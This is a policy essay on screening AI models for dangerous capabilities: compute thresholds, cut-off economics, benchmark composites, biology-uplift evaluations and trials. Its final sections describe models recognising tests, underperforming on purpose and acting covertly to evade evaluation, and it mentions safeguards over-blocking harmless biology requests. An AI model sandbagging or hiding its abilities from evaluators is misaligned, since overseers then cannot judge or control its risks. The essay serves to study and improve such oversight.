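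However, regulators are worried about hacking and biological weapons, not next-word prediction. According to the same report, compute correlates only weakly with average scores across many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single task. A dangerous capability is usually a narrow set of tasks. Compute can therefore help a regulator find the generally strongest models, but it is much less useful for identifying which of them can carry out a cyberattack.

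Sara Hooker's 2024 essay argues that the link is breaking down altogether. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a summary for policymakers from Cohere, the AI company where she led a research group, lists small models that outperform much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beats Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B.

These examples are weaker than they look because they compare models by parameters, and training compute also depends on the amount of data. A model with 8 billion parameters uses as much compute as one with 80 billion if it learns from ten times as many tokens. The smaller model in each pair is also newer, so the comparisons show that developers learn to get more capability from smaller models over time, but not that compute is a poor guide among models of the same age. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that the leading language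 models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

An article by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind makes a stronger case against the proxy. When legislators drafted the EU AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, and more pre-training reliably produced a better model. Developers have since found other ways to improve models, which the compute count captures poorly.

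One is reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem in steps. OpenAI's o1 was probably a version of GPT-4o with this extra training, and it also spent longer on each answer. It scored 77% on a test of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics test, compared with 50%. The added training probably took less than 10% of the compute OpenAI had spent on pre-training GPT-4o, so a compute trigger would hardly register it.

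Another is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance and needed 3% of its training compute. At the same ratio, a copy of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would need only 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below every current threshold. DistilBERT was simple by today's standards, so the ratio may not hold for current models. But developers now routinely distil models because small ones are cheaper and faster to run.

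Capability also depends on what happens after training. A model can perform better if it has software tools or makes many attempts at a problem, and neither adds to its training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that, for this reason, training compute does not determine the capability of the most advanced models.

Yet neither Epoch AI nor Ansari wants to abandon compute as a first filter. Epoch AI expects new capabilities to keep appearing first in the models that use the most compute. If so, a compute trigger is quite likely to catch the first model with a dangerous capability but less likely to catch later ones. Suppose that a capability first appears at 10^26 FLOP and that the compute needed to reach it falls threefold a year. After a little over two years, a developer could build a model with that capability and stay under the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

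### Large harmless models and small dangerous ones

Llama 3.1 405B is probably a false positive of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Its compute was almost four times the threshold, but in 2024 Transformer judged GPT-4 incapable of designing a biological weapon and placed Llama 3.1 405B in the same class. There are probably many other false positives. Of the 33 models above the threshold on Epoch AI's list, Claude Opus 4 was the only one whose developer had treated it as potentially dangerous.

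False negatives are harder to identify because regulators don't evaluate models below the cut-off. The most worrying candidates are biological design models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Scientists use them to design new molecules, but some of what the models learn could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. These models are usually much smaller than the leading language models.

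Executive Order 14110 dealt with this by giving models trained on biological sequence data their own cut-off of 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of its general cut-off. The biological cut-off lapsed with the order, and California and New York have no equivalent. The European threshold applies only to general-purpose models, so a specialised biological model could fall outside it however much compute its training used.

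Small language models can also become good at one thing. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems raised its score from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of the original training compute. Small models still seem to lack the broad reasoning of larger ones, which may limit them in long, varied tasks such as breaking into a network. The risk of a miss is therefore probably greatest when the danger lies in one narrow skill.

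### A formula for the cut-off

After choosing a test, a regulator has to decide where to set the cut-off. Plotting the sensitivity of each possible cut-off against its false positive rate gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The slope of the curve is the sensitivity gained per unit increase in the false positive rate. The curve is steep at first, when lowering the cut-off catches many more dangerous models and wrongly flags few extra safe ones, and then flattens.

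Lowering the cut-off slightly has a benefit and a cost. If p is the base rate, the benefit per model screened is p × the gain in sensitivity × the cost of a false negative. The cost is (1 − p) × the rise in the false positive rate × the cost of a false positive. The regulator should keep lowering the cut-off until the two are equal, which happens where:

slope = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false positive / cost of a false negative)

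Suppose again that 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous, so that (1 − p) / p is 99. A false positive costs $1 million for an unnecessary evaluation, and a false negative costs $100 million more than catching the model would have. The best slope is then 99 × 1/100, or 0.99. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Slope from the row above | False alarms | Total cost of errors ($ million) |
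|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.60 | 0.01 | 60 | 10 | 410 |
| High | 0.80 | 0.03 | 10 | 30 | 230 |
| Medium | 0.90 | 0.08 | 2 | 79 | 179 |
| Low | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 198 | 248 |
| Very low | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.125 | 594 | 594 |

The regulator should lower the cut-off as far as "medium", because each step down to that level has a slope above 0.99 and the next step does not. This cut-off also has the lowest cost in the last column.

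The best cut-off depends on the costs of errors. If a false negative costs $1 billion, the best slope falls to about 0.1 and the very low cut-off is cheapest. If each false alarm also causes a release delay costing $50 million, the best slope rises to about 50, and the regulator should choose the very high cut-off and miss four of the ten dangerous models. A regulator can therefore use a much more sensitive first test if an alarm leads only to an evaluation, not an automatic hold.

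The best slope also depends on the base rate and the confirmatory test. If 100 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, the original costs would give a best slope of 0.09, and the very low cut-off would again be the cheapest. At the original base rate, if evaluators recognise only 80% of the dangerous models they examine, each flag prevents less harm, and the best slope rises from 0.99 to about 1.24.

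No regulator has reliable figures to put into this formula. If a missed model could kill millions of people, the harm from a false negative is so large that the best slope is close to zero, which implies evaluating almost every model. The number of available evaluators then determines the cut-off.

### How the Dutch bowel programme raised its cut-off

The Netherlands began a national bowel screening programme in 2014, inviting people to take a stool test every two years. The initial cut-off was 15 micrograms of haemoglobin, the red protein in blood, per gram of stool. Pilot studies had suggested that 60% of those invited would take part and that 6.4% of participants would test positive. Toes-Zoutendijk, van Leerdam and colleagues (2017) report in *Real-time monitoring of results during first year of Dutch colorectal cancer screening* that about 71% took part and 10.6% of participants tested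 positive.

The first people invited were relatively old, and the programme had bought a different brand of test from the one in the pilots. Demand for colonoscopies soon exceeded what hospitals could provide, and waiting times grew. Erasmus MC (2014), the Rotterdam hospital that helped to evaluate the programme, estimated that the number of colonoscopies needed that year had risen from 28,000 to 64,000. It also estimated that the higher participation and extra positive results would prevent about 300 more deaths a year.

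Officials considered postponing screening for some age groups or leaving out the oldest people. A modelling study found that a higher cut-off would lose the least benefit, and in July 2014 officials raised it to 47 micrograms. The table compares the results with the original plan. Advanced adenomas are growths likely to become cancer.

| | Planned, cut-off 15 | Actual, cut-off 15 | Actual, cut-off 47 |
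|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who tested positive | 6.4% | 10.6% | 6.7% |
| Colonoscopies that found cancer or an advanced adenoma | 51.6% | 42.1% | 49.1% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 participants | 4.5 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| Advanced adenomas found per 1,000 participants | 23.8 | 30.8 | 20.6 |

The change reduced demand for colonoscopies by 37% and false positives by 48%. It also reduced the detection rate by 23% for cancers and 33% for advanced adenomas.

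The researchers then applied the new cut-off to the samples from the first half of the year. It would have missed 132 of the 911 cancers and 1,351 of the 4,319 advanced adenomas. Their figures imply that it would also have avoided about 5,100 colonoscopies, of which about 3,600 had found no cancer or advanced adenoma. The higher cut-off avoids about 2.4 unnecessary colonoscopies for each cancer or advanced adenoma it misses. That can be a reasonable trade-off when colonoscopy appointments are scarce, because an unnecessary colonoscopy also makes someone else wait.

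Critics could object that a programme should not start until it has enough colonoscopies for everyone who needs one, as Wilson and Jungner's principles require. Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues say capacity was not the only reason for changing the cut-off, since the original one was producing more false positives than the country's Health Council had intended. But a later paper by many of the same researchers, *The second round of the Dutch colorectal cancer screening program* (Kooyker, Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues, 2020), attributes the change only to the lack of colonoscopies.

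The second study measured how much the higher cut-off reduced detection. After two rounds, doctors had found cancer or an advanced adenoma in 45.6 of every 1,000 people screened at the higher cut-off both times, compared with 52.6 of every 1,000 who had started at the lower one. For cancer alone, the difference was small and could be due to chance. The second round found many, but not all, of the growths that the first had missed.

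Some people cleared by the new cut-off were at high risk. Among those whose first result was between 15 and 47 micrograms, about 120 per 1,000 had cancer or an advanced adenoma in the next round, nearly eight times the overall rate for that round. An AI regulator that raises its cut-off should therefore keep a list of the models just below it and evaluate those first when staff become available.

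### Too many models above 10^25

The European compute threshold has a similar problem. In July 2024 Cohere objected that no existing model was likely to reach the American or European cut-offs. A year later Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP because the current one would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They thought compute works best for finding the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

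Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed each threshold. They projected that the total compute used for AI would grow about fourfold a year and estimated how much of it would go into training models for release. They then divided that amount among large and small models in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023.

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
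|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The number of models the EU regulates could differ from these forecasts. It could be lower because some of the models will never reach the European market and others may not count as general-purpose. It could be higher because the rules could also cover companies that modify an existing model, which the forecast leaves out. The data include only notable models, so the medians are probably too low. Forecasts of this kind are also very uncertain. Erben and colleagues made their own projections for dates up to August 2026, which ranged from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP.

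The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If a full evaluation took four people three months, and all 36 staff did nothing else, the unit could complete 36 evaluations a year. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply an average of about 37 new models a year above 10^25 FLOP until the end of 2028, and just over 20 above 10^26. They expect the number to rise every year, so the 10^25 threshold would soon require more evaluations than the unit could complete.

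The Commission has not followed the advice to raise the threshold, which Ansari still listed as 10^25 FLOP in September. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one.

A higher threshold would miss more models. For example, a threshold of 10^26 would just miss Claude Opus 4 if the model used a third less compute than Epoch AI's speculative estimate. Erben and colleagues answer that the Commission can still designate a dangerous model below the threshold. But officials can only designate a model they have noticed, and they would receive fewer notifications if the threshold were higher.

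The EU could instead use both figures. Developers would notify the Commission of every model above 10^25 FLOP, which takes little work, and the unit would fully evaluate those above 10^26. The unit could spend any remaining time on models between the two thresholds, starting with the ones that look most capable.

### A threshold that moves with the frontier

A regulator could avoid repeated arguments about where to set the threshold by tying it to the largest training run so far. For example, it could flag every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. Kumar and Manning estimate that this rule would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. The workload would be much steadier than under a fixed threshold.

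The weakness of this design is that a model can fall below the threshold without becoming any safer. At the recent pace of growth, the largest training run will use ten times as much compute in about 20 months. A developer could then train a model with the same compute as today's largest and escape the trigger. That model would probably be more capable than today's largest, because training methods would have improved.

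Whether this matters depends on what the regulator wants to find. Erben and colleagues leave open whether a threshold should give early warning of new capabilities or capture every model that has a certain capability. A moving threshold suits early warning and dangers that fade as society adapts, for instance when companies use AI to find and fix flaws hackers would exploit. It is a poor choice for biological weapons if defences don't improve at the same pace, because the twentieth model that can help make one may be as dangerous as the first.

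The rule would also make planning harder, since one company's training run could change another's obligations. Erben and colleagues add that a leading developer could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. A regulator could reduce both problems by publishing a new threshold twice a year, based on the general trend rather than a single model.

### Users, spending and company size

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025) proposes a trigger based on how many people use a model directly. The trigger is meant for harms such as bias, which become serious when millions of people rely on the same model, even if it isn't especially capable.

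The number of users is much less suitable for finding models that could contribute to a severe attack. A single user may be enough to cause one, and the developer doesn't know how many users a model will have until after its release. A trigger based on user numbers would have missed Claude Mythos 5, for example, despite its hacking skills, because only a small group of partners had access.

Spending on training tracks compute more closely, because computation is a large part of the cost. Erben and colleagues estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million. But the price of computation falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so after four years the same money would buy more than three times as much. Spending is also harder to define than compute, because regulators would have to decide whether to include salaries and failed experiments, and it gives them little extra information.

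A trigger based on the whole company can catch small models that a compute threshold misses. Companies that distil small models often use their own large ones as the teacher, so a rule that covers every model from a developer with a large research budget will also cover these small ones. Epoch AI suggests regulating at this level partly because it avoids disputes over which compute to count. However, such a trigger flags many harmless products from large companies and misses dangerous models from small companies, including modified versions of models whose weights are public.

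### Combining triggers

A regulator can also combine two triggers. Suppose that a compute trigger has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.03, and that a trigger based on company spending has 0.70 and 0.10. If they make their errors independently, the results for 1,000 models, 10 of them dangerous, would be:

| Rule | Dangerous models flagged, out of 10 | Harmless models flagged, out of 990 |
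|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 8 | 30 |
| Company spending alone | 7 | 99 |
| Both (all-positive) | 5.6 | 3 |
| Either (any-positive) | 9.4 | 126 |

For a first-stage test, the any-positive rule, which flags a model that meets any one criterion, is usually better than requiring a model to meet them all. It misses far fewer dangerous models, and evaluators can clear the false alarms if they have time. California and New York instead apply their heavier duties only when every criterion is met.

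In practice, the two triggers' errors would not be independent, because companies that spend little also tend to train with little compute. At worst, the spending trigger would catch only models that the compute trigger also caught. The either-or rule would then find 8 dangerous models, the same number as the compute trigger alone.

The best trigger to combine with compute is therefore one that catches the models compute tends to miss. A lower compute cut-off for models trained on biological sequences would do this for biological dangers. A regulator could also flag any model distilled from one already flagged. Both rules would add fewer false alarms than a lower cut-off for all models.

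### Developers who stay below the threshold

A compute threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. Ansari cites research on several ways to do this, such as building on existing models or using more computation after training. A developer may have good commercial reasons for the same choices, so a regulator can't treat them as evidence of evasion. Erben and colleagues warn that any definition of training compute will encourage designs that meet its wording but defeat its purpose.

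A developer could also report a false figure or keep a training run secret. Transformer considers secret runs very unlikely, because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government with a good chance of being caught. Regulators can check declared figures by comparing the hardware and design calculations, and they can ask cloud companies how much computing power a customer rented. But about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments. Protecting whistleblowers would help with both false figures and secret runs.

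Erben and colleagues also propose looking for models that perform too well for their declared compute. Scaling laws let researchers predict performance from compute, and a regulator can reverse the calculation to estimate compute from benchmark scores. If a developer declares 5 × 10^24 FLOP and its model performs like others trained with 10^26 FLOP, the regulator should investigate.

The developer may have innocently found a more efficient method or trained its model on the output of a stronger one. But a compute trigger misses models that are much more capable than their compute suggests, so such a model should go on to a capability evaluation whatever the explanation. The check can therefore serve as an extra trigger as well as a test of honesty.

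Checking declared compute against benchmark scores can only detect large discrepancies. Epoch AI's estimates of compute from benchmark scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so if a model declared at 8 × 10^24 FLOP seems to have used 1.6 × 10^25, that would not prove that the declaration was false. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the benchmarks. And the comparison would have to use models of about the same age, or ordinary progress in training methods would make every new model look suspicious.

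## Building the confirmatory evaluation

A compute trigger identifies models that might be dangerous, and the confirmatory evaluation has to establish which of them are. No AI evaluation is as reliable as a colonoscopy, but the better ones follow a design that a regulator can copy and improve.

### A virology test from a 2026 system card

Developers describe their evaluations in a system card, a document they publish with a new model. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a test of whether the model helps people plan how to produce a virus.

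The design starts from a threat model, a statement of who might do harm and how. In this case, the threat is that people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, could use the AI model to make and deploy a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic has a separate threat model for well-resourced teams that want to develop new weapons, because a test designed for one of these threats provides little evidence about the other.

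The task has to stand in for the harm without causing any. Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons, 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a virus from synthetic DNA, using a method already in the scientific literature. These participants were more skilled than the people in the threat model, so if they fail even with the AI's help, novices would probably fail too, but their success would not show that novices could do the same. The task also tests only the written protocol, and Anthropic warns that even experts would find a perfect one difficult to carry out.

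For elicitation, Anthropic used a version of the model without its usual safeguards and gave it search and research tools. It also had the model attempt the task alone five times, with more tools, in case the human participants were limiting its performance.

Graders marked each protocol against a 96-point rubric, which included 18 critical points where a mistake would make the whole procedure fail. Counting these mistakes is more informative than an overall grade, because a protocol can be 95% correct and still not work. It is also less subjective than asking experts for an opinion. In the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero out of four.

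A score also needs a comparison. Anthropic compared people using Mythos Preview with six people who had only the internet and with groups who had used older models.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average fatal mistakes, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| People with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 attempts | 4.0 |
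| Anthropic's threshold for concern | | Below 1.8 |

The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet-only group, but even its best protocol had two fatal mistakes. The groups were small, and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, so the differences between models are only approximate.

Other tests compare models with human experts. On a set of virology questions with images, experts averaged 22% and Mythos Preview scored 57%. For a genetic sequence design task, Anthropic's partner had results from 57 people who work in the field, and the first threshold for concern was the score that a quarter of them exceeded.

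The threshold of 1.8 fatal mistakes is 10% of the 18 critical points. If a protocol had a 10% chance of failing at each point, independently of the others, about 15% of protocols (0.9^18) would contain no fatal mistake and so be workable, which is a reasonable level at which to start worrying. At the measured average of 4.3 fatal mistakes, about 0.7% would be workable. Evaluators should fix such a threshold before they see any results, and they can prove they did by registering it publicly, as medical researchers do.

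Mythos Preview did not reach the threshold in this test, but Anthropic still applied its safeguards against known biological weapons. The model had scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long automated virology tasks, both above the 0.80 threshold, and the median expert rating had reached the level Anthropic treats as a meaningful warning. Anthropic concluded that it was hard to be confident either way. In effect, it applied an any-positive rule to its confirmatory tests, which makes sense when a miss would do far more harm than a false alarm.

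### Benchmark scores as a middle stage

A trial with human participants is too slow and expensive to run on every model above a compute cut-off. A regulator can first shorten the list using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that most developers already run. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes how to do this for the EU. The method combines several benchmark scores into one number and compares it with a reference model's.

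Hobbhahn and colleagues demonstrated it on 33 models and four benchmarks covering general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), difficult science questions (GPQA-diamond), mathematics (MATH-level-5) and programming (HumanEval). They put the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its spread. They then applied principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so this sum captured 69% of the variation. They interpret the sum as general capability. To calculate it, they write each benchmark score as a fraction and multiply it by a weight (3.27 for science, 2.60 for general knowledge, 2.30 for mathematics and 1.98 for programming). They then add the results and subtract 5.25.

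The reference model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. Llama 3.1 405B, which the European compute threshold probably flagged wrongly, scores 0.52, so this middle stage would have cleared it. The highest score is 3.11, for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. The composite therefore seems to reflect gains from reasoning training that a compute count largely misses.

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose running the benchmarks in steps to save money. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. The others go on to the science and mathematics benchmarks, and only models that do well enough there go on to the remaining ones and receive a combined score. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a benchmark is too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one person more than three days. On their own data, the 65% rule removes 19 of the 33 models and none of the nine that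 match or beat GPT-4o.

However, one of the 19 was DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model that ranked 31st because it kept running out of space before answering. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out the error and describe the table as an illustration, but a regulator who applied the steps automatically would have cleared one of the more capable models on the list. The previous section's check for models that perform too well for their declared compute should therefore also flag surprisingly low scores, so that someone investigates them before they are accepted.

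Small errors matter less, because roughly 96% of all pairs of models stayed in the same order when the researchers added random noise of about five percentage points to every score. Deliberate underperformance is a greater risk, although developers use these benchmarks to advertise their models and would lose customers with a low score. If the regulator gets a much better result than the developer with the same method, Hobbhahn and colleagues would use the regulator's result.

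The composite's main limitation is that it measures general strength, not danger. A model that is mediocre overall but exceptional at biology would score poorly and not receive a full evaluation. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of EU practice, that developers rely on established benchmarks that were not designed to measure the systemic risks in the law. A regulator could add at least one benchmark for each danger and send any model that scores high on one of them to a full evaluation, whatever its composite score.

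The composite also can't find models that the compute trigger missed if only flagged models take it. Since it takes so few resources, a regulator could also ask for the scores of models somewhat below the compute cut-off. The reference model would need regular review. By July 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues considered OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic reference than GPT-4o, and they recommend an update every six months. But if the reference always moves up with the frontier, models that are just as dangerous as before will drop out of screening, as they would under a moving compute threshold.

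### How companies choose models for a full assessment

AI companies have their own versions of this sequence. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls compute "at best" an initial filter and reports that most company frameworks rely on capability thresholds.

The clearest two-stage framework was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in the versions that applied from October 2024 to February 2026. In a preliminary assessment, Anthropic checked whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one it had comprehensively assessed. A fourfold rise in effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods) was one trigger for a new comprehensive assessment.

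Anthropic's current policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has no such number. Under it, the company publishes a report on the risks of all its released models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It also has 30 days to publish such an analysis after determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research.

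In practice, the light check is now a comparison with a stronger model that Anthropic has already assessed. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research. In July, it judged that the chemical and biological risk from Claude Opus 5 did not exceed that from Mythos 5. The Mythos 5.1 card says Anthropic may skip the most laborious tests, such as trials with human participants, for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its conclusions.

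This saves a lot of work, but an error in the assessment of Mythos 5 would carry over to every model that Anthropic compares with it. The word "significantly" also leaves the decision to the company. A fourfold rise in effective compute was an imperfect measure of capability, but an auditor with access to the records could check whether a model had reached it. A regulator could make the trigger checkable again by defining it as a set increase in a composite benchmark score.

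The consequences of a positive result have changed too. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current version separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

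### When a benchmark can no longer rule danger out

Many evaluations are designed to rule out danger. If a model can't answer virology questions as well as an expert, it probably can't guide a novice through producing a virus. A high score doesn't prove that it can, because answering questions is only part of the work. Such a test has high sensitivity and modest specificity, which is acceptable as long as many harmless models get low scores.

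Until early 2025, companies could cite results below the expert level as evidence that their leading models were safe. Then OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). Once every new model exceeds the threshold, dangerous and harmless models are equally likely to test positive. The likelihood ratio is then 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds, so evaluators can conclude from a positive result only that they can't rule danger out.

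The same has happened to Anthropic's automated tests of AI research. Mythos Preview exceeded the best human results on all of them, and by September the company had stopped running them for Mythos 5.1. It now judges that danger mainly by how well the model does research inside the company and whether AI is speeding up the company's progress, both of which outsiders would find hard to check.

Developers have responded by applying safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent that July. This has become routine at Anthropic, whose Mythos 5.1 card says the company has "conservatively treated" earlier models as able to help with known biological weapons and treats the new model the same way. It has also become harder to judge whether a model could help experts develop a new weapon. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed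 that threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It still restricted the use of Mythos 5, and later Mythos 5.1, for some legitimate biological research.

In November Anthropic again released its leading model in two versions, one public and one less restricted, as it had with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for the less restricted version.

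Some of the models treated this way are probably false positives, and this burdens their users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that when Fable 5 came out, its safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but some of the requests they caught were harmless. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that two months later the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. Anthropic continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons.

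A less obvious drawback is that nobody may ever find out whether the alarm was right. The Mythos Preview card says that when safeguards are already in place, Anthropic may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the answer matters less to the overall risk. That is sensible for the company, but a regulator needs the answer to work out how many alarms are false.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

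The closest thing to a reference standard for biological danger is a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and their safety classifiers were turned off.

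Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to produce a type of virus that laboratories use to deliver genes and that does not cause disease. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

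Access to AI made no clear difference to the main result. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference just missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

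Claude Opus 4 was among the models that participants could use, so the trial partly followed up an alarm that Anthropic had raised a month earlier. The result is consistent with the alarm being a false positive for novices, but doesn't prove it. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

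A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect, and it corresponds to the sensitivity of a test. The researchers estimated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because so few people finished the core tasks. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. Evaluators could instead choose tasks that more novices can finish, or measure how far each person gets.

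The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would stop many attackers. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to ask what had gone wrong, and a determined attacker might learn to use the models better. The researchers warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. It applies to novices using mid-2025 models and is only weak evidence of what a current model could do for a team of experts.

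The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, one of whose researchers helped to lead it. Time was a bigger obstacle than money. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. METR therefore proposes laboratory trials about twice a year, each covering several models, to check what benchmark scores mean in practice. Developers would still use benchmarks for each release.

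This resembles how medical researchers validate a cheap test against an expensive one. But METR limits the proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse by tightening safeguards on a model it still controls. This excludes models with published weights.

### How an evaluation misses a dangerous model

Poor elicitation is the most common cause of a false negative. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts and keep the best one (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought it was unlikely to have greatly underestimated the model's capabilities.

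The software around a model can have a large effect on its test results. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, a model tries to make a piece of code run faster. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard supporting software and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental version. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speedup with eight hours of work and a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours, so the same model was below the eight-hour mark with the standard software and well above the 40-hour mark with the experimental version.

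Evaluators also can't test a model with tools that don't exist yet. METR points out that other companies may take months to build products that make a new model more useful. Hong and colleagues mention specialised biology systems that appeared after their trial and make fewer of the errors that held their participants back. A negative result is therefore evidence about a model with the tools used in the test, and it becomes less reliable as tools improve.

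Some models also do worse in a test than they could. The simplest cause is refusal, which evaluators can usually see and try to avoid by testing a version without safeguards. But Anthropic reports that even such a version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of harmful or sensitive biology tasks. Anthropic does not think this changed its conclusions.

More seriously, a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes and may be better at acting covertly. The company's current policy also warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. Anthropic found somewhat stronger covert abilities in Mythos 5.1 than in earlier models, but still considers strong covert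 abilities unlikely. This judgement is hard to verify because it rests partly on tests that a model with such abilities might also recognise.

The abilities that make an AI model dangerous may also help it to recognise a test, so the sensitivity of an evaluation could fall as the danger rises. A tumour cannot recognise a test, and it usually becomes easier to find as it advances.

Average sensitivity would conceal this. Suppose that eight of ten dangerous models are moderately capable and two are extremely capable, and that an evaluation detects 95% of the first group but only 50% of the second. Its overall sensitivity is 86%, even though it misses half of the models that could do the most harm. A regulator should ask for sensitivity at each level of capability. Evaluators could estimate it by training some models to underperform and checking how often the evaluation detects them, although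 a model that has learned to underperform without such training might behave differently.

### What to require of the second test

As with HIV tests, the second test should make different errors from the first. In the earlier worked example, the compute trigger flagged 9 dangerous models and 79 harmless ones. If the second test catches 90% of these dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones, about half of the models it flags will be dangerous. But a test of general knowledge might flag half of the harmless models, because large models tend to score well on such tests. Even if it also caught 90% of the dangerous models, only about 17% of those it flagged would be dangerous. Evaluations that require long practical work, or that measure what people achieve with the model's help, are less likely to repeat the errors of a compute count.

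Human evaluations are slow, and they also produce errors because the groups are small and experts disagree. In an outside review of the biological verdict on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR notes how much the verdict depends on evaluations that people have to run. A regulator should therefore want at least one automated test and one human test for each danger.

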